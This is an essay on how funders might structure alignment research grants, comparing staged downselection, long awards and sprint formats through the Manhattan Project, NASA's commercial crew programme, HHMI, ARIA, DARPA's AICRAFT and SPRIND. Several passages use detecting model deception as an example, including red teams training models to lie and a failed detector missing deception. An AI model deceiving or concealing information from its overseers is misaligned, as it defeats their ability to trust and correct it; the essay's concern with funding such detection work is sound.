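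A gate's reliability therefore depends on when the funder measures final value. Judges who rank alignment methods by how useful they will be in three years could be right to cut a team whose method would be the best in fifteen. The funder loses nothing by that cut if superintelligence arrives in three years, but if it takes fifteen, the funder has dropped the best method, and the researchers who understood it may have moved on.

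Limited support, like that which the centrifuge received for 14 months, is a cheap hedge against being wrong about the deadline. In the £20m programme described earlier, the funder could give each of the four teams cut at the first gate another £150,000, enough to keep one or two people per team working for a year. This would cost £600,000, or 3% of the budget. The teams couldn't build anything large, but their code and knowledge would survive until the funder had better evidence.

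### How thermal diffusion came back

Thermal diffusion survived almost by accident. The government's Uranium Committee evaluated it in 1940 but didn't make it a main route. President Roosevelt then made the bomb an Army programme and excluded the Navy from its deliberations, but the Navy kept paying for Abelson's research, mainly because it wanted nuclear power for submarines. According to the Department of Energy, Groves wasn't up to date with this work.

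By spring 1944 both large enrichment plants were in trouble. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant* quotes an interview in which Abelson recalled being told to bring a summary of his results to the balcony of the Warner Theatre, where a naval officer, William Parsons, would meet him. Parsons went on to Los Alamos, the laboratory that was designing the bomb. In late April its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote to Groves that Abelson's experiments deserved a closer look.

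Oppenheimer proposed using thermal diffusion to enrich the uranium fed into the electromagnetic machines, rather than to replace the other methods. Thermal diffusion used enormous amounts of steam and was a poor way to make bomb-grade uranium on its own, but it could quickly raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to nearly 0.9%. An electromagnetic machine processes a roughly fixed amount of uranium a day, so if each kilogram going in contains up to a quarter more uranium-235, the machine can collect up to a quarter more without being changed.

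Groves approved a new plant, S-50, in late June. The builders copied the Navy's pilot plant and had 90 days to make 2,142 identical columns, each 48 feet high, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant*. S-50 fed slightly enriched uranium to the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, whose product then went to Y-12 for the final stage. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013) credits S-50 with shortening the war by about three weeks. That figure can only be a rough estimate, but it is plausible because S-50 improved the feed of the other two plants.

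Thermal diffusion was easy to underrate because people usually asked which method could do the whole job. Funders could make the same mistake if they rank alignment methods one by one at a gate. Suppose a thorough check for deception costs £1 per conversation, so checking a million conversations costs £1m. A rival team has a crude probe that costs almost nothing and flags 5% of conversations, including 80% of the lies and many false alarms. On its own, the probe would rank well below the thorough check. But running the thorough check only on the flagged conversations would cut the bill to £50,000 and still cover 80% of the lies. For a company that can't afford to check everything, the combination is much better than either method alone.

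To find such cases, judges could ask whether a team's method would improve the leading one before they cut the team. In the example, they would need to test the two methods together, which the teams have little reason to arrange while they compete for the same place.

Abelson's work also survived because a separate organisation, the Navy, funded it for its own reasons. Alignment research has several funders, and an approach that AISI drops might continue at a company or with money from Coefficient Giving. This protection is weaker if the funders consult the same experts or treat one funder's rejection as a reason to say no themselves. It works better when funders know about each other's projects. If Groves had followed the Navy's research in 1943, S-50 might have been ready when the larger plants started up.

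### From five companies to two

NASA's commercial crew programme was a more deliberate form of staged downselection. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA could send astronauts to the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. It decided to pay companies to develop spacecraft that they would own and NASA would hire. The figures below are from *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

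| Round | Companies funded | Total |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Five: Blue Origin, Boeing, Paragon, Sierra Nevada, United Launch Alliance | $50m |
| April 2011 | Four: Blue Origin, Boeing, Sierra Nevada, SpaceX | $315.5m, after additions |
| August 2012 | Three: Boeing ($480m), SpaceX ($460m), Sierra Nevada ($227.5m) | $1,167.5m |
| December 2012 | Three: Boeing, SpaceX, Sierra Nevada (certification plans) | Nearly $30m |
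| September 2014 | Two: Boeing ($4.2bn), SpaceX ($2.6bn) | $6.8bn |

Losing teams cost NASA relatively little. The companies that didn't win a contract in 2014 had received about $400m in total, roughly 5% of all the money awarded. In the £20m alignment programme, eliminated teams get about a third of the money. NASA could keep the share low because building and flying a spacecraft costs far more than designing one. An alignment team's last year of work may not cost so much more than its first.

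SpaceX received nothing in the first round. If NASA had let only the original five companies compete for later awards, as the £20m programme would, it would have excluded the company that has since flown nearly all its astronauts. An alignment funder could similarly keep one or two places open at each gate for outside teams. Some strong teams might then skip the first stage and wait, but most would probably enter because it offers six months of funding.

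In 2014 NASA scored the three remaining bids. Sierra Nevada protested the result, so the scores appear in the ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews such disputes.

| | Boeing | SpaceX | Sierra Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission suitability, out of 1,000 | 913 | 849 | 829 |
| Confidence based on past work | Very high | High | High |
| Price used in the comparison | $3.01bn | $1.75bn | $2.55bn |

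According to GAO's *Sierra Nevada Corporation* (2015), the NASA official who selected the winners considered Boeing's bid the strongest on technical quality and past performance, and worth its higher price. The official thought SpaceX had responded least well of the three to NASA's earlier technical feedback, and that SpaceX and Sierra Nevada were more likely than Boeing to have large delays. NASA made two awards because the work was complex and risky, and a second company would give it more options.

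### What happened to Starliner

All three companies had proposed to have their vehicles certified by the end of 2017, but none met that date. SpaceX's Crew Dragon was certified in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, when Boeing's Starliner was still uncertified.

Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed, and for a while the capsule couldn't move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA later decided to bring Starliner back empty, and a thruster on the crew module also failed during that return. According to the investigation described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, one more failure in the same set would have killed anyone on board. The two astronauts, Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore, had expected to be away for about eight days but came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025,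 after more than nine months.

In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published that June, found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space and its use of components that had flown before. NASA had therefore accepted unrealistic schedules. It also hadn't used its right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator.

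Experience had helped Boeing in the 2014 scoring too. Alignment judges also look at track records, and AISI's assessors scored applicants on team capability. A good record can make judges less likely to check the work itself, as seems to have happened with Boeing, though one misleading record doesn't make experience a bad guide in general.

NASA's decision to rank Sierra Nevada last has held up better. After losing in 2014, the company won a contract to carry cargo in a version of the same spaceplane, Dream Chaser. In 2026 the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* reported that the date of its first flight was still uncertain. Losing the crew contract may have slowed the company down, so the delay is imperfect evidence that NASA ranked it correctly. It still fits the idea that judges can often recognise the weakest team even when they can't tell which of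 the best two will succeed. That would favour cutting the weakest teams first and keeping at least two until late in the programme.

### What the second team cost and what it bought

NASA might have chosen either company if it had made only one award. Boeing had the best scores, but price counted for about as much as everything else combined, and SpaceX was far cheaper. The value of the second contract depends on which company NASA would otherwise have left out. The development prices below are from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). They exclude regular flights, which NASA would have had to buy anyway.

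| If NASA had chosen only | Company left out | Its development price | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | SpaceX | $1.2bn | Certification in 2020 and 12 crewed missions by June 2026 |
| SpaceX | Boeing | $2.2bn | One crewed test flight, which returned without its crew |

If NASA had chosen only Boeing, it would have had no American vehicle for its crews from 2020 until at least 2028. In 2019 the inspector general warned that if neither capsule was ready, the station's US section would soon have only one crew member instead of four, cutting research time over six months from 1,786 hours to 143. A new Soyuz took three years to build, so NASA couldn't have quickly bought extra Soyuz flights. When Starliner's thrusters failed in 2024, there would have been no Crew Dragon to bring Williams and Wilmore home.

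The contract with SpaceX may also have paid for itself. Twelve missions with four seats each cost about $2.6bn at the 2019 estimate of $55m a seat. NASA was paying an average of $79.7m for the Soyuz seats it bought to cover the delays. At that price, the same 48 seats would have cost $3.8bn. The difference is about $1.2bn, the same as SpaceX's development price. NASA paid more for later Crew Dragon flights, so the true saving is probably smaller, but it still covered most of the development price.

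The Boeing contract looks poor by comparison so far, but in 2014 NASA thought Boeing was the safer choice. NASA couldn't have known which contract would turn out to be the insurance, so the fair price of having two teams is somewhere between the figures in the two rows.

Keeping two teams also distorted NASA's judgement. In 2016 it agreed to pay Boeing $287.2m above the fixed prices in its contract, partly to keep Boeing in the programme. The inspector general considered $187m of this unnecessary and noted that SpaceX never got the chance to offer an alternative. Investigators of the 2024 flight named the programme's wish for two successful providers as one of three root causes, because it led managers to accept more risk. Some staff felt they had to prove that Starliner was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on Boeing.

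An alignment funder that keeps a second approach as insurance could slip into the same habit. Programme managers who have told their board that they have two working tests for deception will be reluctant to hear that one doesn't work. The funder could guard against this by having people outside the programme decide whether a method has passed, and by keeping only one team if only one deserves to continue.

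A second team also gives little protection if it depends on the same thing as the first. NASA's two working cargo spacecraft come from different companies, but both now launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9, so a fault in that rocket could ground them. Crew Dragon and Starliner use different rockets, which is part of what NASA was paying for.

Starliner may still be useful. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's guaranteed missions from six to four, the first carrying only cargo. In September 2026 NASA added crew missions again and announced plans to certify a new rocket (NASA, 2026). The cargo flight is due in January 2027 and the first regular crew flight in mid-2028, according to Emily B (2026) in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*. SpaceX plans to retire Dragon by 2030, the last full year of the station's planned life, and Emily B expects NASA to rely on Starliner towards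 the end. If so, Boeing will have become SpaceX's backup about 14 years after NASA hired both companies.

### Physical tests and alignment

Both programmes could correct their rankings because physical tests eventually showed which options worked. Chemists and physicists could measure how much uranium-235 a plant produced. NASA could see whether a capsule brought its crew home, so nobody now needs a panel to decide whether Crew Dragon or Starliner was ready first.

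Even so, NASA was slow to act on its tests. Ground tests had suggested that Starliner's thrusters might overheat, and thrusters then failed on its uncrewed flights in 2019 and 2022. Investigators often stopped before they found the underlying cause, and NASA accepted the risk and put two people on the next flight. A disappointing score on a test for deception is much more open to interpretation than a broken thruster, so managers could probably explain that away too.

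Alignment failures may also be harder to notice. Groves reconsidered thermal diffusion because K-25 and Y-12 were visibly behind. A deception detector that has stopped working might report no deception, just as a working one would for an honest model. The funder would then have no reason to return to the methods it had dropped.

If every team had to hand over working code when it left the programme, the funder could instead retest the dropped methods on each new generation of models, both alone and combined with the leading method. This would take an engineer a few weeks, and a method that came last on a 2026 model might do much better on a 2028 one.

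## Long awards that tolerate early failure

The main alternative to staged downselection is to choose able people, fund them for years and not drop them when their first ideas fail. The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that supports biomedical research. Its investigators keep their university posts, but HHMI employs them for seven-year terms that it can renew indefinitely. The Transmitter reports that each term is worth about $11m. Applicants describe their plans only in broad terms, because HHMI is choosing the scientist more than the project.

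Funding people rather than projects makes sense if good researchers often find that their original plan was wrong. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, has a similar five-year scheme called the Pioneer Award. According to the research blog Nintil, 7 of 21 early winners ended up working on something other than what they had proposed. A funder that judged those seven on their original projects would not have been judging the work they ended up doing.

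### Why the threat of a cut favours safe work

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a funder and a researcher who work together for two stages. In each stage the researcher can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance of success is unknown. The new method is less likely to work at first, but if it works once it becomes the better choice. The funder sees only whether each stage succeeds.

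A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of a cut. The conventional method works 60% of the time. There is a 45% chance that the new method always works; otherwise it never works. A team that tries the new method and fails goes back to the conventional one.

| Expected number of successful stages | Conventional method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Cut after a failed first stage | 0.96 | 0.90 |

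With no cut, a team that wants as many successes as possible should try the new method. The cut takes away the second chance after a failure, which is worth 0.6 of a success on average. Teams fail first 55% of the time with the new method and 40% of the time with the conventional one, so the cut lowers their expected successes by 0.33 and 0.24 respectively. That difference is enough to make the conventional method the better choice.

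Manso then works out the cheapest way to pay someone to explore. The funder rewards success in the second stage but pays nothing for early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce it. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The funder may even pay for early failure, if failing is better evidence of exploration than succeeding twice. Failing is better evidence in the example above, because a team using the new method is 1.38 times as likely as a safe team to fail at first, but only 1.25 times as likely to succeed twice.

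Cuts can also help in this model, because they deter shirking. Their overall effect depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to shirk or to choose low-risk projects. Many alignment researchers already work hard for reasons other than money, so low-risk projects are probably the bigger temptation.

Manso also finds that a series of short contracts is a more expensive way to encourage exploration than one long contract, and sometimes can't do it at all. The researcher has to believe that the funder will forgive a bad start, and a funder that decides afresh at each stage can't promise that. But researchers need feedback after the first stage to tell whether to change methods, so an early review is useful even if nobody is cut.

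### An experiment with a lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in laboratory experiments with 379 people. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different recipe and price. Participants could either fine-tune the manager's strategy or give up some early profit to look for a better one.

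| How participants were paid | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits miss a target | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with $2.50 for anyone who misses the target | 59% | 65% |

Adding the threat of a cut almost halved the share of participants who finished at the best location. A small payment for those who were cut seemed to undo much of the damage, though the evidence for this is weaker. The figures in the last column leave out people whose game ended early, who were 18% of the group without the payment and 27% of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location at period 10, the threat was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of the payment could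 easily have been due to chance.

In 2025, researchers at three universities in China and Singapore registered a repeat of the experiment. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* covers only the first three payment schemes, so it won't test the threat of a cut.

Participants spent an hour selling imaginary lemonade, which is very different from doing research. They also had to reach a fixed target to avoid being cut, whereas a competitive gate would require them to beat others. Ederer and Manso note that their prediction about termination depends on setting a target that people can reach without exploring.

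How a competitive gate affects risk-taking depends on how many teams survive it. Suppose nine of ten teams do safe work of similar quality. The tenth tries something with a 30% chance of beating them all, and otherwise comes last. If the judges keep six teams, the tenth has a 30% chance of surviving, compared with 60% if it had also done safe work. If they keep only one, its chance is still 30%, but safe work would have given it only 10%. Severe cuts can therefore encourage risky work, as long as that work can succeed before the gate.

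### What happened to Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same pattern among working scientists. They compared changes in the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with changes in the work of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI appointees on measures such as career age, past NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers from the scientist's own laboratory.

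Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output by 39%, and the number of papers among the top 1% most cited by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues saw this as a sign of risk-taking, since choosing better scientists should produce more hits but not more flops. But flops rose by about as much as total output, so they may not have become a larger share of the work. The stronger evidence for exploration is that HHMI investigators changed topics more and that a wider range of journals cited them.

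The 96% figure probably overstates the effect of the appointment. Nintil points out that a more conventional statistical method in the same paper gives 43%. HHMI also interviewed candidates, so it may have spotted talent that doesn't show up in publication records. In the unweighted data, its appointees already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, and 2.7 times as many by the end of their careers. The award also combines more money, time and freedom, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from tolerating failure.

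A survey of US professors suggests that grant length has only a small effect on research strategy. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors how they would use a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. Realistic changes in size or length altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors may not predict their own behaviour well, but the tenure result matters for alignment funders because many alignment researchers work at non-profits and have no permanent job. A three-year grant alone may not make them more willing to take risks.

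Long awards also mean fewer awards. In an evaluation of the Pioneer Award that Nintil describes, experts rated the winners' papers well above those of similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants. But the winners' papers received fewer citations in total than the papers from most random sets of ordinary grants with the same total cost. The Pioneer Award may still be the better choice if one great result matters far more than many decent ones. The evaluation did not measure top papers per dollar, which would settle the question.

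### HHMI makes cuts too

HHMI's awards are themselves staged. HHMI reviews investigators before renewing their awards, and according to Nintil it renews more than 80%. Azoulay and colleagues found that the first review was fairly lenient. Investigators thought the reviewers cared more about whether they had started new and uncertain projects than about what they had achieved. The second review depended much more on results.

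Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, investigators who fail a review keep their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two more years, so that they can look for other funding. An investigator who fails the first review therefore normally gets nine years of support, compared with six months for a team that fails the first gate in the £20m alignment programme described earlier.

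HHMI can be patient partly because it chooses established scientists, who must have run their own laboratories for at least seven years. Few alignment researchers have a record that long, because the field is young. A funder that wants to back newcomers has much less evidence to judge them by at the start, so it has more to gain from watching them work for a year before making a large commitment.

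Committing to fund a project through early failure also makes some projects too expensive to start. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) argues that investors who tolerate failure choose less radical projects because they give up the option to stop. Suppose a project's first stage costs £0.5m and its second £3m. If the first stage goes well, the finished work is worth £12m on average, and if it goes badly, £0.5m. A funder that can stop after the first stage should back the project if the chance of a good start is above about 6%. A funder that has promised to pay for both stages needs a chance of about 26%. Staged funding therefore lets a funder try more radical ideas, though it may make researchers more cautious once they have started.

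This advantage depends on the first stage being informative. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied venture capitalists who had begun giving small sums to many start-ups and dropping more of them. Investment shifted towards ideas whose prospects could be tested quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies whose early experiments were more expensive and less informative. In alignment, theory would probably lose funding in the same way.

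Early cuts may also change what researchers propose. Someone with a five-year idea may never submit it to a programme that cuts teams after six months. Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and stop the unpromising ones early, but the model takes the list of projects as given, so it leaves out this effect.

### Long awards and short timelines

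Seven-year terms suit a field where researchers expect to need decades of discoveries. An HHMI-style award made now would come up for renewal in late 2033, well after some alignment funders expect superintelligence to arrive. AI may also change enough by then to make the original problem irrelevant.

Short timelines weaken the case for exploration as well as the case for long awards. In Manso's model, a new method is worth trying because the researcher can use the results in later stages. If the earlier example had only one stage, the conventional method would be better, with a 60% chance of success instead of 45%. But if conventional methods will fail on highly capable models, their successes on current models are worth much less. Someone who expects both short timelines and that failure should still want exploration, but only the kind that can produce useful results within a year or two.

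For staged downselection, this suggests fewer cuts and a later first one. The £20m programme could start with six teams instead of ten and pay them at the same rates for 18 months, which would cost £9m. The judges would review the work at six months but cut nobody. At 18 months they would keep three teams and give each £3m. The two stages would cost £18m in total, and another £1.5m would fund each of the three losing teams for six more months at their latest rate. The funder would be backing four fewer teams, which is a real loss if the best results are worth far more than the rest.

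The extra six months would help researchers as well as encourage risk-taking. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) studied what happened to laboratory staff when NIH funding was interrupted. In laboratories that depended on a single main grant, staff earnings fell by 20% relative to comparable staff, and some people left research jobs in the US. Interruptions of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so even a brief gap seems enough to lose people. Laboratories with several grants were largely protected. Alignment teams that depend on one staged award are more like the single-grant laboratories, and a funder that is short of researchers can't easily replace the ones who leave.

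Judges should also count a well-run negative result in a team's favour. In the earlier example, the new method fails 55% of the time even when the team does everything right, so cutting every team that fails would mostly punish bad luck. Manso notes that a funder with even imperfect evidence of how a researcher worked should use it as well as the results. Judges could therefore decide separately whether an approach deserves more money and whether the team does. A team that showed convincingly that its probes can't detect a certain kind of deception might keep its place and move to another approach.

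A team could exploit this rule by testing an idea that nobody expected to work. To prevent that, the funder could agree with each team at the start on why the idea might succeed, which test result would count against it, and what other researchers would do differently if it failed. A negative result would then earn credit only if it came from the agreed test and outsiders could reproduce it.

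## Staged awards in AI research at ARIA, DARPA and SPRIND

The nearest precedent for staged downselection in alignment research is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. A later gate gives judges more evidence, but ARIA stopped its staged competition in 2025 because it doubted that the problem would still be worth solving by then. DARPA has since funded much shorter trials of alignment ideas, and SPRIND is running a full three-stage contest for new kinds of AI, not for alignment.

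### ARIA's £18m award

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan to balance supply and demand on a power grid. A second set of AI tools, which ARIA called the gatekeeper, would check the plan against a mathematical model of the grid and a written safety requirement, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. The grid operator would use the plan only if it passed, and would otherwise fall back on a more cautious one.

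ARIA wanted one organisation to develop the AI models for this. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, it planned to choose the organisation in two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £1m in total | £18m |
| Winners | Up to five teams | One non-profit |
| Length | 3.5 months | Two years, from early 2026 |
| Work | Write a full proposal | Do the research |

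ARIA hoped that Phase 1 would let more teams prepare a careful proposal and make the large award less risky. Each Phase 1 team would have one or two full-time people. Teams could discuss their ideas with the programme director, David Dalrymple, and the scientific director, Yoshua Bengio.

Teams did not need Phase 1 funding to apply for Phase 2. ARIA's Phase 2 call, *Safeguarded AI* (June 2025), says the agency had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1. ARIA paid those teams to write the same application that newcomers wrote at their own expense.

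The application allowed up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for organisational ones, such as what powers the board would have and how the organisation would protect its research. ARIA had a good reason to emphasise these, since it thought the technology could be dangerous if it leaked. Applicants also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6m if they won, but they didn't have to produce a research result before ARIA chose the winner. The judges could therefore learn a lot about whether a team could run a trustworthy organisation, but much less about whether its research would work.

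For the same £1m, ARIA could have asked each team to run a small experiment. It asked applicants to propose measures of progress, find out how well off-the-shelf tools scored on them, and predict how the scores would change, allowing for general improvements in AI. If the Phase 1 teams had measured those scores in June and again in September, ARIA would have had direct evidence on the question that led it to end the competition.

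ARIA also reserved the right to share the main ideas in one team's governance answers with other applicants, though not the team's recruitment plans. This is a milder version of the compulsory sharing in Bhattacharya's simulations of Navy contests. ARIA's provision probably did little to discourage the teams, because a research team rarely wins because of a good idea for a board structure.

### Why ARIA stopped the competition

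By autumn 2025 Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose nobody. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the skills the £18m was meant to develop would probably soon appear in ordinary commercial models. Close to the application deadline, Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping straight away, and the chief executive agreed. Until then it hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could stop so late.

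Later evidence mostly supports the decision. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a team that used general-purpose AI, which had no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Verification was one of the skills ARIA had wanted to pay for. Another was writing mathematical models of physical systems. The zlib result is weaker evidence about modelling, because a power grid is much harder to describe exactly than a compression program.

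The £18m went instead to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which any company's AI models could use. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, says in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had also come to think timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely.

ARIA also cancelled a second selection, which would have followed several months of work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications of the programme's methods. ARIA had intended to narrow these to between two and four areas in July 2026 and turn them into products. But the plan assumed that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and rapid progress had disproved that assumption, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

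The nine teams could still finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is still developing the work with industrial partners, so the money wasn't wasted even though the next stage didn't go ahead.

Both cancellations happened for reasons unrelated to the quality of the teams. ARIA had warned Phase 2 applicants that it might fund nobody, but only if it lacked confidence in their proposals. Even an excellent proposal couldn't have restored the value of the work. People who spent months on an application of up to 50 pages may hesitate to enter another competition like this. A funder could reduce this problem by promising each shortlisted team a fixed payment if it cancels the competition for reasons unrelated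 to the teams. Paying five teams £50,000 each would cost £250,000, or about 1.4% of an £18m award.

### What the planning phase saved and what it cost

ARIA spent at most £1m on Phase 1 and kept the £18m. If it had made the full award in April 2025, it might have spent much of that money on developing skills that commercial models were about to acquire anyway. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe this option to stop, but their argument concerns news about the project, whereas ARIA stopped because of news about the problem.

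The planning phase also meant that research would start nine months after the first call, and delay gives AI progress more time to make the work obsolete. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that a problem stops being worth funding, and that the research takes 24 months and costs £18m.

| Plan | Average spending | Chance the problem still matters at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start at once and commit the full £18m | £18.0m | 48% |
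| Spend nine months and £1m on planning, then commit £18m if the problem still matters | £14.7m | 37% |
| Start at once and stop paying when the problem no longer matters | £13.0m | 48% |

The third plan costs the least and adds no delay. It assumes that the funder notices at once when a problem has lost its value, which is optimistic. It also assumes that the funder can pick an equally good team without the planning phase. Planning would be worth the delay only if the team chosen afterwards produced results worth about 30% more.

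Some alignment problems are more exposed to this risk than others. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make models better at mathematics and programming, so a funder that pays for those skills competes with much larger budgets. The companies have weaker commercial reasons to find out whether a model is concealing information, and that problem may become more important as models improve. Before comparing the teams at each gate, judges should therefore ask whether the problem is still unsolved and whether AI companies will probably solve it anyway.

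### Eight-week sprints

In May 2026 ARIA announced a replacement designed around the speed of AI progress. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20m for teams to build security-critical software and prove mathematically that it behaves as specified. The teams work in eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, each team builds and verifies a piece of software.
2. For one week, an independent red team tries to break it.
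3. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and agree a new target with ARIA.

The programme runs from September 2026 to the end of November 2027, which leaves room for seven or eight sprints. ARIA resets the targets so often because AI is greatly reducing the work this kind of proof takes, and a target that looks ambitious in September might be easy by the following spring. Verifying 9,300 lines of code for seL4, the core of a secure operating system, once took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 test, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for between 27% and 82% of tasks, depending on the programming language.

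The red team is needed because a proof covers only what is in the specification. For example, a team could prove that a login system never admits anyone with the wrong password, and the system could still write correct passwords into a file that an attacker can read. The red team can see the builders' work throughout the six weeks, and its report must include enough evidence for others to reproduce any successful attack.

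ARIA set aside £2m to £3m for the red team, or 10–15% of the original £20m budget, and the attack and review take up two of every eight weeks. It expected the red team to handle three to five teams at once, but ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22m. Unless the red team has grown, each system may get less attention than ARIA planned. An alignment funder that used one central red team would need to decide how many teams to fund before setting the red team's size.

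ARIA uses the sprints to review teams more than to eliminate them. It agrees the next target with each team and doesn't rank the teams against each other, though it may give extra money to one that is close to real-world use. Cuts would be hard to add, because the teams help to choose their own targets and would have a strong reason to pick easy ones. New teams can join at the start of a later sprint, which avoids the problem NASA would have had if it had excluded SpaceX for missing the first round. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further round of applications closed on 31 October 2026.

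An alignment funder could use the same sprint format for work that produces something testable in six weeks, such as a deception detector. The red team could train models to lie in ways the detector's builders hadn't seen, and the next sprint could use a more capable model. Theoretical work wouldn't fit this schedule. Ammann describes the programme's theory and tools as long-horizon bets, and ARIA funds them separately from the cybersecurity sprints.

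### Two-week pilots at AICRAFT

AICRAFT, which DARPA funds and the software company AE Studio runs, has an even shorter first stage. It offered six alignment researchers a two-week pilot each, with applications due by late March 2026. Applicants wrote a 500-word summary of an idea and the early evidence they would look for. AE Studio's engineers do at least 60 hours of work on each chosen idea, while the researcher directs them for about four hours in total and receives $1,000. AE Studio can then recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months.

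AE Studio thinks alignment researchers have more ideas than engineering time to test them. If that is right, this design largely avoids one of the main drawbacks of parallel teams, which is the time spent on work that the funder later drops. All six pilots together take about 24 hours of alignment researchers' time and 360 hours of engineering, or nine working weeks for one person. If DARPA extends only one, the other five will have used 300 engineering hours. In the £20m programme described earlier, the four teams cut at the first gate would each have spent six months on their projects.

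The pilots may also be easier to compare than the work of separate teams, because AE Studio does the engineering for all of them. A weak result is less likely to mean that a researcher hired a poor programmer. But AE Studio would presumably also do the engineering for the extra three months, so it has an interest in finding at least one pilot worth extending. DARPA could ask an outside reviewer to read all six reports before it decides.

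Two weeks is very little time to test a high-risk idea. Suppose one idea in five would eventually work, and a two-week pilot gives a promising result for 60% of those ideas and 20% of the rest. A promising result then raises an idea's chance of working from 20% to 43%, while a disappointing one lowers it only to 11%. On these invented figures, a pilot is a decent way to find ideas that deserve more money, but a disappointing result doesn't prove that an idea has failed.

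AICRAFT's six pilots can address quite different questions, so the program isn't staged downselection in the strict sense, and its judges have to compare unlike results. Ideas that need a long training run or months of theory are at a disadvantage whatever their merit. Some people in the field object to military funding on principle, which may keep other good ideas out.

AICRAFT's approach might work best as a stage before the first gate. The £20m programme could start with 30 two-week pilots at, say, £15,000 each, for a total of £450,000. It could then choose its ten teams based on pilot results as well as proposals. It should probably keep a few places for ideas that can't be tested in two weeks.

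### SPRIND's ten AI laboratories

SPRIND's Next Frontier AI Challenge is much closer to the standard form of staged downselection. It aims to create European AI laboratories that can compete with those in the US and China, and doesn't fund alignment research. In July 2026, SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams, chosen from applicants in more than 30 countries. To qualify, a team had to present an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on one important measure, such as energy use or the amount of training data needed.

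The lengths below come from SPRIND's presentation for applicants, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026). The amounts are the maximum each team can receive.

| Stage | Length | Teams | Money per team | Total | Part going to teams that are later cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 10 | €3m | €30m | €21m |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 | €8m | €48m | €24m |
| 3 | 9 months | 3 | €15.5m | €46.5m | None |
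| All | 24 months | | | €124.5m | €45m |

The three finalists can each receive €26.5m. Together that is €79.5m, or 64% of the total. The other 36% goes to the seven teams that SPRIND cuts. The four cut after the first stage receive €12m between them, and the three cut after the second receive €33m. Most of the duplication cost therefore comes from keeping six teams for the second stage.

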